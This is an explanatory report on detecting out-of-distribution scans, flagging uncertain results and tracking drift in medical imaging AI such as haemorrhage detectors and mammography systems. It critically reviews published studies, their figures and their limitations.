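| Method | Pulmonary embolism | COVID-negative | Kidney cancer | Healthy pancreas |
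|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.6% / 38.4% | 86.6% / 49.3% | 95.7% / 23.3% | 94.6% / 34.3% |
| Energy | 88.6% / 39.9% | 89.3% / 43.0% | 95.8% / 17.5% | 93.5% / 30.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 87.3% / 45.1% | 84.5% / 58.5% | 99.2% / 3.1% | 99.2% / 2.8% |
| Random forest, hand-designed features | 88.7% / 41.1% | 91.3% / 30.0% | 96.2% / 11.8% | 96.1% / 17.2% |
| RF-Deep | 95.8% / 15.2% | 93.3% / 25.5% | 100.0% / 0.1% | 100.0% / 0.0% |

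Mahalanobis distance stopped nearly all the abdominal scans but accepted about half of the chest scans with the wrong disease. RF-Deep was the best method in every column. If 10 embolism scans arrived among 1,000 lung cancer scans, RF-Deep would stop eight or nine of the 10, but it would also wrongly stop about 50 of the lung cancer scans.

On the COVID-negative scans, the random forest with hand-designed features came within 2 percentage points of RF-Deep's AUROC, and the confidence intervals overlap substantially. This doesn't quite fit the paper's claim that RF-Deep beat the next best method on near-OOD scans by 4 to 7 points, with non-overlapping intervals.

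RF-Deep did worse on both near-OOD groups when it had not been trained on scans from the same dataset. For the results in the table, the researchers trained a separate forest for each foreign dataset, using other scans from that dataset. When they instead left a dataset out of training and tested on it, FPR95 rose from 15.2% to 25.7% for embolism and from 25.5% to 43.2% for the COVID-negative scans. The energy score, which needs no foreign examples, had an FPR95 of 43.0% on the COVID-negative scans, so RF-Deep lost its advantage on that measure when that group was left out of training.

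Results were better on two further datasets that the researchers kept out of training entirely. A version that averages several forests had an FPR95 of 25.9% on COVID-positive chest CTs and 9.8% on breast cancer CTs, where plain Mahalanobis distance also had an FPR95 of 9.8%. But the COVID-positive scans come from the same public collection as the COVID-negative scans used in training, so they were not wholly unlike the training data.

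The size of the outlined region also affects detection. When the network outlined no more than 4.3 cubic centimetres of supposed tumour, the averaged version missed 69% of the embolism scans and 54% of the COVID-negative ones. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan recommend that version when nobody can predict what kind of foreign scan will arrive, as is usual in a hospital.

RF-Deep can be trained reasonably well on about 20 normal and 20 foreign scans, and it adds half a second or less to an analysis that takes 18 seconds. But it needs the network's inner features, so the vendor of a black-box product would have to build it in.

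### Detecting the disease or the scanner

In most of these experiments, the normal and foreign scans come from different collections, so they differ in scanner, settings and hospital as well as in disease. A detector can achieve a high AUROC by responding to any of those differences.

Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this may inflate the scores of the best method in their comparison, the Mahalanobis distance that combines all layers. Early layers respond to simple properties such as edges and intensity, which change with the equipment. On brain MRI, the method had an AUROC of 100% for scans that differed from the training data only in the scanner or the type of MRI. That makes its 99.5% on the near-OOD scans hard to interpret, since it might have flagged the stroke scans even if the patients had never had strokes. The method did much worse on the tissue benchmark, where one group of images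 came from the same scanner and institution as the training data and differed only in the type of cell.

A detector that reacts to equipment can be useful if the AI fails on new scanners, but if the AI works well on them, the hospital gets many needless alarms. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan tested for this by withholding groups of lung cancer scans from RF-Deep's training. When they withheld all the scans from one manufacturer, about 10% of those scans later triggered false alarms. When they withheld scans made with one group of reconstruction kernels (settings that make CT images smoother or sharper), 44% did. They attribute the higher rate to other settings that happened to be used with those kernels. Even if they are right, a hospital that adopted the same combination of settings could find almost half its suitable scans flagged.

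Newer tests try to separate the causes. *CLASP* (2026) treats healthy chest X-rays and those showing pneumonia as normal, then tests separately on adults with other findings and on children. The normal images come from a subset of the collection that supplies the other findings, so equipment should explain less of the difference. The benchmark removes images that would otherwise appear in both groups. Its brain MRI test still has the old problem, because the healthy brains and the tumours come from different collections.

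### The Invisible Gorilla effect

Artefacts, or foreign objects within an image, are a further difficulty because no header field records them. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that artefacts are often harder to detect the less they resemble the training data, although one would expect the opposite. Detection tends to be better when the artefact looks like the part of the image that the model relies on than when it doesn't. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

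The February 2026 study covered 40 detection methods and seven benchmarks, but its radiology test was narrow. The researchers trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, where the heart appears as a bright region. They added a square covering 1% of the image at a random position, varied its brightness, and measured how well Mahalanobis distance detected the altered images. AUROC was 6.3% lower on average for the darkest squares than for the brightest.

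To check that the heart was responsible, the researchers darkened it in every image and trained new networks. The dark squares were then easier to detect, and AUROC fell by an average of 4.3% from the darkest squares to the brightest. This reversal is good evidence that the effect depends on what the network has learned to look for. However, the effect is modest, and it was measured with one family of scores and with squares that no real X-ray contains. The researchers present the squares as a diagnostic tool and don't claim they are realistic.

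The large effects were in photographs of skin. These contained real artefacts, such as ink marks and colour charts that doctors had left in the picture, and the model had to tell malignant from benign lesions, which are reddish. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. To check that colour was the cause, the researchers also recoloured the charts digitally, and most methods still did worse on colours unlike those of skin lesions. On the real artefacts, feature-based methods lost an average of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for confidence-based methods. The missed artefacts also made the classifier less accurate, by 20 points for purple ink and 9 for black ink.

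The two-feature example suggests why. In the skin networks, the directions that responded most to an artefact's colour tended to be those in which the training images already varied most (a rank correlation of 0.47). Mahalanobis distance divides by that variance, so a large change in colour adds little to the distance, as with the clip that pushed A up to 3. Anthony and colleagues measured this correlation only in skin images, so this explanation for the chest X-ray result is plausible but has not yet been demonstrated.

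They tried two remedies on the skin images. Varying the colours at random during training helped some methods and hurt others, and the strongest version lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points. Deleting the five most colour-sensitive directions before computing the distance narrowed the gap more consistently, but the researchers needed examples of artefacts in different colours to find those directions. They learned the directions from colour charts and applied them to ink, which suggests some ability to generalise, but a radiology department would have to work out which artefacts to collect.

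The study also shows that the advantage for red ink disappears or reverses with some choices of layer. The published figures use the best setting for each method, but a hospital that doesn't know which artefacts to expect has no sure way to find that setting.

### Spending a small review budget on uncertain scans

If neither normal scans nor a fixed set of foreign examples is enough, a hospital could keep collecting examples after installation. *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a way to do this by adding to an existing detector. Images arrive one at a time, and a person judges at most 5% of them, so the method takes very little of the doctors' time.

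CHILD first selects images for a doctor to review. It keeps every score so far and finds the cut that best separates them into a high group, which it treats as normal, and a low group, which it treats as foreign. The software requests a review when an image's score falls in a narrow band just on the normal side of the cut, because the most dangerous mistake is to accept a foreign image as normal. The doctor doesn't need to know about the training data. They give a diagnosis or say whether the image is within the product's intended scope, and the software translates that into "normal" or "foreign".

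The software then files the image's features under the label and uses them to correct later scores:

$$S_{\text{final}} = s + 0.08\,(\delta + H)$$

Here $s$ is the original score. The term $\delta$ is the new image's similarity to the closest confirmed normal image minus its similarity to the closest confirmed foreign one. If the best match has a similarity of at least 0.8, $H$ is +1 for a normal match and −1 for a foreign one. Otherwise, $H$ is zero. Because the AI itself never changes, the method is easier to control than one that retrains itself on unlabelled scans.

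Averaged over four datasets, FPR95 fell from 72.63% to 60.26% and AUROC rose from 75.5% to 81.9%, but the gains were very uneven. Two of the datasets contain photographs of skin and two contain microscope images of tissue; none is from radiology.

| Dataset | FPR95 before | FPR95 with CHILD |
|---|---|---|
| ISIC-4 (skin) | 85.4% | 67.7% |
| Skin-40 (skin) | 75.7% | 73.7% |
| NCT-CRC (bowel tissue) | 51.3% | 22.4% |
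| BreakHis (breast tissue) | 78.1% | 77.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from ISIC-4 and NCT-CRC. When Ye and colleagues chose images for review at random but kept the rest of the method, average FPR95 was 62.5%, about 2 points worse than with the full method. On the bowel tissue, random selection did better, with an FPR95 of 17.9%. Most of the benefit seems to come from having some confirmed examples, regardless of which images are chosen.

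The researchers used the benchmark's labels in place of physicians' answers, so every answer was immediate and matched the label they later used to grade the detector. In a hospital, a tired radiologist might label a foreign scan as normal, and the software would then become more likely to accept similar scans. Even with perfect answers, the detector accepted about 60% of foreign images at the 95% threshold.

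### Unusual scans, ordinary scans and wrong results

All these scores measure how unusual a scan is, but the hospital needs to know whether the AI's result is wrong. A network may read an unusual scan well. In the liver study, Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours gave conspicuously high scores to six images from one patient, who had a large tumour and was missing segments of the liver. The quality of the AI's outlines on those images varied widely, so a high score was not a reliable sign of a bad outline.

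*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) checked this more directly for three findings in three public collections. It used two established OOD detectors to pick out unusual X-rays, then compared the classifier's AUROC on those X-rays with its AUROC on the whole test set. The average gap was 7.7 percentage points for one detector and 5.3 for the other. These gaps are absolute, so they may include groups of flagged X-rays on which the classifier did better than usual. The paper's own method, which groups images by their frequency content, was more useful and found clusters with an average gap of 10.3 points, but the classifier was still far from failing on all unusual X-rays.

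The opposite case, an error on an ordinary scan, such as a missed sliver of blood on a head CT, is probably more common. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans are OOD, and the AI is wrong on 20% of those and 5% of the rest. It makes 4 errors on the OOD scans and 49 on the others. A perfect OOD detector would flag all 20 OOD scans, 16 of which the AI had read correctly, and would miss 49 of the 53 errors.

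## Flagging individual AI results that may be wrong

To catch the other 49 errors, a monitor has to estimate the chance that the AI's result on each scan is wrong, even when the scan looks ordinary. The obvious starting point is the AI's own probability. When a haemorrhage detector reports a bleed with a probability of 88%, the report has a 12% chance of being wrong, but only if the detector's probabilities are calibrated.

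### Calibration

A detector is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the disease is present. Of the scans it gives an 80% probability of bleeding, 80% should show a bleed. Developers check this by taking scans with known findings, grouping them by the detector's probability, and counting the bleeds in each group. Neural networks are often overconfident, so only 80% of the scans given a 95% probability might show a bleed.

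Temperature scaling, a common repair, divides every logit by a constant $T$ before the softmax step. Developers choose the $T$ that best fits a set of scans with known findings. With $T = 2$, logits of 2 and 0 become 1 and 0, and the probability of a bleed falls from 88% to 73%. The most probable answer stays the same. A hospital can do this for a black-box product that reports probabilities, but not for one that only answers yes or no.

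Calibration is a property of groups of scans and a poor measure of how useful the probabilities are. If 5% of patients are bleeding, a detector that gives every patient a probability of 5% is perfectly calibrated but useless for identifying which patients are bleeding.

It also breaks when prevalence changes. Suppose developers calibrate a detector on scans of which 41% show a bleed, and a hospital then uses it where 5% do. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. If bleeds and healthy brains look the same in both places, the correct odds at the hospital are

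$$4 \times \frac{0.05/0.95}{0.41/0.59} \approx 0.30$$

which is a probability of about 23%. An alert that looks quite safe is then wrong more than three times in four.

Researchers often train models on an artificial mix of sick and healthy patients, so the outputs often can't be read as probabilities of disease. In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) balanced the cancers and non-cancers in each batch of training mammograms, and they therefore treat their model's outputs as scores rather than probabilities of cancer. A cut-off on a score can also need adjusting. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography AI ran on 9,266 live cases at 12 British sites, the data differed enough from earlier data that the researchers had to recalibrate the cut-off.

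### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

Another approach is to vary the model slightly and see whether its answer changes. During training, developers often use dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. They normally turn dropout off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the model on the same scan perhaps 50 times, and measure how much the answers vary. The result is fairly stable if the probability of a bleed stays between 85% and 91%, but not if it ranges from 30% to 99%, even if the average is similar.

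This method was the most common among the 30 studies in *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare*, a 2022 review in which 24 of the studies were about medical imaging. *Uncertainty-aware deep-learning model for prediction of supratentorial hematoma expansion* used it on head CT to identify patients for whom a model confidently predicted whether a bleed would grow.

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design, each trained from a different random starting point. The networks learn slightly different things, and the differences between their outputs serve as the measure of uncertainty. An ensemble takes more computation than a single network because developers have to train and run every network in it.

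Monte Carlo dropout needs access to the inside of the network, and a deep ensemble needs the network's design and training data, so a hospital can't apply either to a black-box product. Neither method guarantees how often a confident answer is right. If the training scans contained few thin bleeds along the skull, every version of the network may miss such a bleed and give the same wrong result.

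### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does come with a guarantee. It replaces the AI's single answer with a set of answers, and the guarantee is about how often the set contains the truth. For a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. The hospital collects scans with known findings that the developers didn't use for training, say 99 of them.
2. For each scan, the software computes 1 minus the probability that the AI gave to the correct answer. A high score means that the AI did badly.
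3. The software sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off $q$. (For $n$ scans and an error rate of $\alpha$, the rank is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.)
4. For a new scan, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least $1-q$.

Suppose $q$ is 0.6, so an answer needs a probability of at least 40%. A scan with an 88% probability of bleeding gets the set {bleed}. A scan with a 55% probability gets {bleed, no bleed}, which shows the radiologist that the AI can't rule out either answer. If $q$ were 0.3, an answer would need at least 70%, and the second scan would get an empty set. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* describes the same four possible sets (yes, no, both or empty) for any yes-or-no diagnosis.

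The proof is short. If the new scan comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks. There is therefore a 90% chance that it is among the lowest 90, in which case the correct answer is in the set. In general, for a scan $X$ with true answer $Y$ and prediction set $C(X)$,

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The AI doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated for this to work. A worse AI just produces less informative sets.

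The guarantee is much weaker than it sounds, though, because it is an average over all patients and all the calibration sets the hospital might have collected. With 99 calibration scans, the share of sets that contain the truth at one hospital could easily be anywhere from about 83% to 95%. The guarantee also doesn't apply to the single-answer sets, the ones a clinician would rely on. If 20% of scans get both answers, an overall rate of 90% means that only 87.5% of the single answers are correct, because the sets with both answers always contain the truth.

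Rare diseases are a bigger problem. At 5% prevalence, a system that always returned the set {no bleed} would include the correct answer 95% of the time but miss every bleed. Computing separate cut-offs for bleeds and non-bleeds fixes this by giving a guarantee for each group. However, collecting 99 bleeds at that prevalence means labelling about 2,000 scans.

The guarantee also does not carry over to different patients. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) showed that changing the mix of diagnoses in the test set is enough to break it, and recommends reweighting the calibration scans to match the mix the hospital expects. Using a separate cut-off for each diagnosis also protects against this, provided that each disease looks the same as before.

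Prediction sets can fail badly in a new population. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), which used kidney disease data and no images, aimed for sets that contained the true diagnosis for 90% of patients. The rate fell from 97% in the original population to between 22% and 25% in a new one. Two of the models still gave a single answer for nearly every patient, and that answer was wrong for about three quarters of patients. The paper argues that such a fall gives the operator an immediate warning. In practice, the operator can't detect the fall until the true diagnoses are available, because the sets looked confident throughout.

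Detecting a change in the patients doesn't show whether an AI's prediction sets are still reliable. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), which used non-imaging data from the COVID-19 pandemic, statistical tests detected a change on every task, but the share of sets that contained the correct answer ranged from 12% to 100%. The tests could not distinguish the tasks where the sets failed badly from those where they remained reliable.

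### Five models checking a black-box haemorrhage detector

The Stanford monitor mentioned earlier, the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM), can check a black-box product because it does not need access to the product's internal workings. It is in effect a second haemorrhage detector that runs alongside the first. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) built the monitor from five networks with different designs and trained them on 18,370 public head CTs.

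The radiologist sees a confidence level, shown in green, yellow or red, based on how many networks agree with the commercial product. The researchers set the thresholds with advice from radiologists, after looking at how accurate the product was at each level of agreement.

| AI's result | Increased confidence (green) | Similar confidence (yellow) | Decreased confidence (red) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | All 5 agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0, 1 or 2 agree |
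| No bleed | All 5 agree | 1 to 4 agree | None agree |

A negative result therefore turns red only if all five networks find a bleed. The preprint does not describe a separate set of scans for choosing the thresholds, so the reported gains may be slightly overstated.

The test set contained 2,919 CT studies from Stanford, of which 1,315 showed a haemorrhage. The preprint gives these counts for an FDA-cleared detector:

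| AI's result and the five networks | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bleed, all agree | 632 | 21 |
| Bleed, at least one disagrees | 151 | 39 |
| No bleed, all agree | 847 | 117 |
| No bleed, at least one disagrees | 697 | 415 |

The preprint's row labels, "ICH positive" and "ICH negative" (ICH is intracranial haemorrhage), could refer to either the AI's answers or the true diagnoses. They must be the AI's answers, because the 783 correct positives and 532 wrong negatives then add up to 1,315, the number of true bleeds.

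This also means that the detector's sensitivity was only 60%, with a specificity of 96%. That sensitivity is poor for a cleared product and may reflect an unusually hard set of scans. At a hospital whose detector misses fewer bleeds, the monitor would have fewer errors to find.

If a hospital treated any disagreement as an alarm, it would catch 454 of the 592 errors (77%), but 848 of its 1,302 alarms (65%) would be false. The test set had far more bleeds than most departments see. At 5% prevalence, the same rule would raise an alarm on about 457 of every 1,000 scans, and 91% of those alarms would be false.

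The other 138 errors passed with full agreement. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* describes these as a small minority, 4% of cases, but they make up 23% of the AI's errors. Of the 138, 117 were missed bleeds that would have appeared in green.

### Gains and false alarms at three prevalences

With the actual thresholds, the monitor raises far fewer alarms and catches far fewer errors. Fang and colleagues resampled their data to prevalences of 30%, 15% and 5% and calculated how much more accurate the AI's results would be if a radiologist corrected every error marked in red. The false-alarm rate measures red warnings on correct results. The last two columns below use the detector's sensitivity and specificity to convert both figures into numbers of scans.

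| Prevalence | AI's result | Relative gain in accuracy | False-alarm rate | Errors flagged per 1,000 scans | False alarms per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Bleed | 4.7% | 0.89% | 8 | 9 |
| 30% | No bleed | 3.4% | 1.1% | 23 | 11 |
| 15% | Bleed | 11% | 0.45% | 10 | 4 or 5 |
| 15% | No bleed | 1.4% | 1.3% | 11 | 13 |
| 5% | Bleed | 38% | 0.14% | 11 | 1 |
| 5% | No bleed | 0.41% | 1.4% | 4 | 14 |

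The percentages come from the May 2025 preprint. The final version, published in *npj Digital Medicine* that October, has much the same results. In *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*, Carey gives the final version's largest gain for positive results as 38.57%, with false alarms still under 1%.

At 5% prevalence, the detector reports about 65 bleeds per 1,000 scans, and only 30 are real. Correcting 11 of the 35 false ones raises the number of right results from 30 to 41, which is the 38% gain. The gain is large mostly because so many of the AI's positive results were wrong to begin with.

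The study then compares gains directly with false-alarm rates, although they are percentages of different things. The gain is relative to the AI's correct results of one kind (positive or negative), whereas the false-alarm rate appears to be a share of all scans, the only reading that fits the figures for positive results at all three prevalences. At 30% prevalence, warnings about positive results show a gain of 4.7% against a false-alarm rate of 0.89%, yet slightly more than half of these warnings are false. The percentages are less favorable for warnings about negative results, but those warnings find 23 missed bleeds and raise 11 false alarms.

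Warnings about negative results may be worth the false alarms even at low prevalence, though the researchers disagree. At 5% prevalence, a radiologist would take a second look at about 18 scans per 1,000 and could find four missed bleeds. Many radiologists would probably accept that, since a missed bleed can be fatal and a second look takes minutes. A better objection to these warnings is that the detector misses about 20 bleeds per 1,000 scans at this prevalence, and 16 of them would get no red warning. Overall, the thresholds flag about 32% of false positives and 19% of missed bleeds.

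For a patient with a head injury in an emergency department, the table's 5% rows are the closest match. When the researchers counted haemorrhages in 8,935 recent studies at their own institution, the prevalence was 6.5% in the emergency unit, 9.1% among outpatients and 34.8% among in-patients. Carey and Stanford Medicine both associate emergency care with the 30% prevalence, at which the monitor's warnings about negative results perform best, but that figure is closer to the in-patient one.

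### No radiologist used the monitor

The main objection to these results is that the gains are hypothetical. Fang and colleagues assumed that radiologists would read every flagged scan correctly, and no radiologist read any scans with the monitor's help. If radiologists corrected only half of the flagged errors, the gains would halve and the false alarms would stay the same. Radiologists are unlikely to correct every flagged error, because the networks tended to disagree on subtle bleeds and things that resemble them, such as calcification and tumours.

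The study's baseline is also the AI working alone. In ordinary use, a radiologist reads the scan too and would find many of the AI's missed bleeds without a warning. The monitor's contribution is the errors that radiologists correct only because of its warnings, and the study can't show how many there are.

The researchers worry that green results could even do harm, because full agreement on a wrong answer may give clinicians false confidence. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a study that gives some reason to expect this. When the AI had missed cancers, radiologists found fewer of them with AI than without it.

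A hospital that wanted its own monitor would need labelled scans for every disease. The monitor performed nearly as well with a quarter of the training data (4,592 studies), and four or five networks were enough. But the public dataset's licence allows only academic and non-commercial use. The researchers don't know whether the commercial detector's developers trained on the same dataset. If they did, the detector and the monitor would be more likely to fail on the same scans. Fang and colleagues report in their policy brief that the monitor's performance differed by sex, age and race, probably because some groups were underrepresented in the training data or differed between the training and test sets.

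### Uncertainty scores in mammography

Mammography researchers usually build the uncertainty score into the AI itself. In the largest such test in this report, Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands applied an AI to 41,469 past screening exams from 15,522 women, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). The exams included 332 cancers found at screening and 34 interval cancers, which were found between screening rounds. The researchers set thresholds on exams from half of the women and tested them on exams from the other half.

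They compared eight uncertainty scores, according to HealthDay's *AI mammography interpretation model with uncertainty quantifications can reduce radiologist workload* (2025). The one they chose was the entropy of the average probability of cancer in the most suspicious region. For a probability $p$, entropy is

$$H = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The score is 0 when $p$, the AI's own probability, is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 when $p$ is 0.5. It therefore mainly measures how close $p$ is to 0.5. *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* notes that such simple scores did at least as well as more complex ones.

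The AI's predictions were classed as certain for 38% of exams, and its AUROC was 0.96 on those and 0.87 on the rest. Some of that gap probably comes from the grouping itself, because if the uncertain exams mostly have middling scores, the AI will almost by definition separate cancers from non-cancers less well among them. Cancer was about as common in the certain group (9.8 per 1,000) as in the uncertain group (8.6 per 1,000), so the certain group didn't consist only of obviously healthy women.

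In a simulation where the AI alone decided the exams for which its result was certain and two radiologists read the rest, cancer detection and recall stayed about the same as with double reading. The AI confidently dismissed one cancer that screening had found, a ductal carcinoma in situ (an early cancer confined to the milk ducts) in a 52-year-old woman. The two radiologists had disagreed about it. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result. All the exams came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines, so other programmes would have to check the thresholds on their own data.

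Shafie and colleagues tried to put a statistical bound on the cancers that such a system dismisses. They count the cancers among the exams with the lowest scores, then use the Clopper–Pearson method, an exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes, to find an upper limit on the cancer rate with 99% confidence. During training, they also recalculate the dismissal threshold and penalise the model for scoring cancers close to it. When at least 98% of cancers had to stay above the threshold, the model could dismiss 19.7% of 5,997 Canadian cases, but only 14.3% of the exams in a second dataset.

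Such a bound can be well above the observed rate. The Canadian data contained 149 cancers, so meeting the 98% target means having at most two among the roughly 1,184 dismissed cases. Two would be an observed rate of 0.17%, but by a rough calculation the 99% upper limit would be about 0.7%, four times as high. The bound also applies only to women like those in the data. A clinic elsewhere could recalculate it, but the researchers counted a normal Canadian case as cancer-free only after at least two years without an interval cancer. To apply the same standard, the clinic would need to wait that long or have archived cases with enough follow-up.

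In late 2026, Kim, Kim, Bahl and Do presented a framework at the RSNA conference that shows the uncertainty to the radiologist. It puts each AI result in one of three zones: a reliable positive, a reliable negative, or an uncertain result for which radiologists should rely on their own judgement. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports these averages:

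| | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| Standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| AI with the three zones | 95% | 94.6% |

(The article's summary gives the last sensitivity as 93%.) Negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct.

There are reasons for caution about the jump of more than 20 points over standard AI. The report doesn't give the number of radiologists or mammograms, and Bahl calls for larger studies. A negative predictive value as low as 66% is possible only if cancer was very common in the test set. If the radiologists' specificity was between 60% and 90%, roughly half of the cases were cancers, compared with about 9 in 1,000 in the Dutch programme. At the Dutch rate, radiologists with the same sensitivity would have a negative predictive value above 99% without any AI, so AI could barely improve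 it.

Specificity, positive predictive value and AUROC didn't differ significantly between the groups. A large rise in sensitivity with no clear change in AUROC might mean that radiologists simply called more cases suspicious when they had the zones, or that the study was too small to detect a difference in AUROC. The published averages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. If it's the first, many more healthy women would be called back in a screening programme.

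## Tracking a deployed system for drift

A monitor that checks one result at a time can't show that a detector which used to miss one bleed in ten now misses two in ten. Drift like this also needs a different response from a single odd scan. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, point out that flagging one odd scan rests on the assumption that the AI still works on the others. If the whole stream of scans has changed, the hospital may have to recalibrate the AI, have the vendor retrain it or take it out of use.

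They define drift as any change over time in the joint distribution of images $x$ and diagnoses $y$, which has two parts:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

$P(x)$ is the distribution of images the system receives, and it changes when the hospital buys a new scanner. $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of a diagnosis given the image. It changes if, for example, radiologists adopt a stricter definition of an enlarged heart, even though the X-rays look the same. Software that monitors only the images can detect the new scanner but not the new definition.

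### What a hospital can track, and how soon

| What to track | Example | When it is available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Patients' ages, scanner software version, image features | Same day | Any loss of accuracy that leaves the images looking the same |
| Outputs | Share of scans that the AI flags | Same day | A fall in sensitivity for a rare disease |
| AI–radiologist disagreement | Share of reported bleeds that the AI didn't flag | When the radiologist signs the report | Errors that both make |
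| Accuracy against a reference standard | Sensitivity measured by biopsy and follow-up | Weeks to years | Recent changes, and changes that have affected few diseased patients |

A hospital can easily track the outputs of even a black-box product, because it only has to count flags. But these counts are a poor guide to missed disease. Suppose 1% of screened women have cancer and a mammography AI recalls 11% of those screened. If the AI's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, it recalls one fewer woman per 1,000, and its recall rate falls from 11.0% to 10.9%.

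Disagreement has the same weakness if the hospital counts it over all exams, because one extra missed cancer per 1,000 exams is hard to notice among about 100 false alarms. The change is much easier to see if the hospital counts only the exams on which a radiologist reported cancer.

The hospital most wants to know whether the system is accurate, but accuracy takes the longest to measure. A biopsy result may take only days, but a screening programme learns of many missed cancers only when the women develop symptoms. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the British evaluation of Google's system, followed women for 39 months in its retrospective part.

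### Control charts

All these quantities vary from day to day even when nothing important has changed. A control chart, which factories have long used to monitor production, shows the expected range of variation and raises an alarm when a value falls outside it. According to *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022), a good chart keeps false alarms below a chosen rate while detecting important changes as early as possible.

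Zamzmi and colleagues adapted control charts to the images that go into an AI. In outline, a chart of daily averages works like this:

1. A neural network turns each scan from a reference period into features. The software scores how similar each scan's features are to the average.
2. The software calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of those scores.
3. Each day, it averages the scores of the $n$ new scans.
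4. It raises an alarm if the daily average falls outside these limits:

$$\mu \pm \frac{3\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The square root is there because an average of many scans varies less than a single scan. The same chart works for a rate, such as the share of exams that the AI flags. If the usual rate is $p$, then $\mu = p$ and $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

When nothing has changed and the daily values follow a normal distribution, a chart with these limits gives a false alarm about once in 370 days. A hospital that keeps 20 independent charts would get one roughly every 18 days. Someone has to investigate each alarm, which can involve the vendor, radiologists, IT staff and a statistician.

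### The mammography upgrade that tripled an AI's recall rate

Researchers ran an AI on stored mammograms from a breast screening site and found that its recall rate tripled after a routine upgrade to the mammography software. The AI was not in live use, so no woman was recalled because of it. The Royal College of Radiologists' account reads as though it was. The account also combines two separate findings when it says the recall rate tripled until the AI was flagging nearly 50% of exams.

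The original study used 55,916 exams from a screening service in north-east Scotland, taken between 2016 and 2019 on five mammography machines of the same model. The AI was Mia, a commercial product that gives each exam a score and recalls the woman if the score reaches a threshold. With the vendor's preset threshold, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the service actually recalled 5.0%. The threshold suited the site poorly, and the upgrade had little to do with the difference.

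The researchers then gave the vendor part of the data so that it could choose a threshold for the site. With the new threshold, the recall rate on each upgraded machine jumped on a particular date. The image headers showed that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8, although nobody had updated the AI.

| | Version 1.7 | Version 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's monthly recall rate | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
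| First human reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

Would a control chart have caught this? Take a usual recall rate of 11% and a service that performs 200 exams a day. The upper limit is then

$$0.11 + 3\sqrt{\frac{0.11 \times 0.89}{200}} \approx 17.6\%$$

Even at 23.8%, the lowest monthly rate after the upgrade, the chart would almost certainly raise an alarm on the first day. The same is true of the RCR's account, in which the rate tripled to nearly 50%, because that implies a usual rate of about 16% and an upper limit of about 24%.

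That calculation assumes that all the machines change at once. In Scotland, the service upgraded four machines at different times and didn't upgrade the fifth during the study. The service was also smaller, with about 75 exams per working day. Suppose five machines share those exams equally, one of them is upgraded, and the AI's recall rate on it rises from 11% to 30%. A weekly chart for that machine alone would have about a 93% chance of raising an alarm in the first week. A weekly chart that pools all five would have a little over a 25% chance, because the other four machines dilute the change. It is therefore better to chart each machine separately, even though each chart has fewer exams and having more charts creates more chances for false alarms.

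To track drift, the hospital needs a record of which software made each image. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* lists at least nine software versions or combinations of versions, including 1.7 and 1.8, for one manufacturer's images in a mammography dataset.

The vendor eventually set one threshold for each software version. On 45,444 exams that the vendor hadn't used to set the thresholds, Mia's recall rate fell from 48.3% to 13.0%, which removed about 16,000 recalls. Mia also flagged fewer of the 303 cancers found at screening, 277 instead of 298. The first human reader had flagged 261. Mia flagged only 47 of the 138 interval cancers, although the RCR writes that recalibration kept sensitivity high for these too. Flagging those 47 would still be useful, because the human readers had passed all 138.

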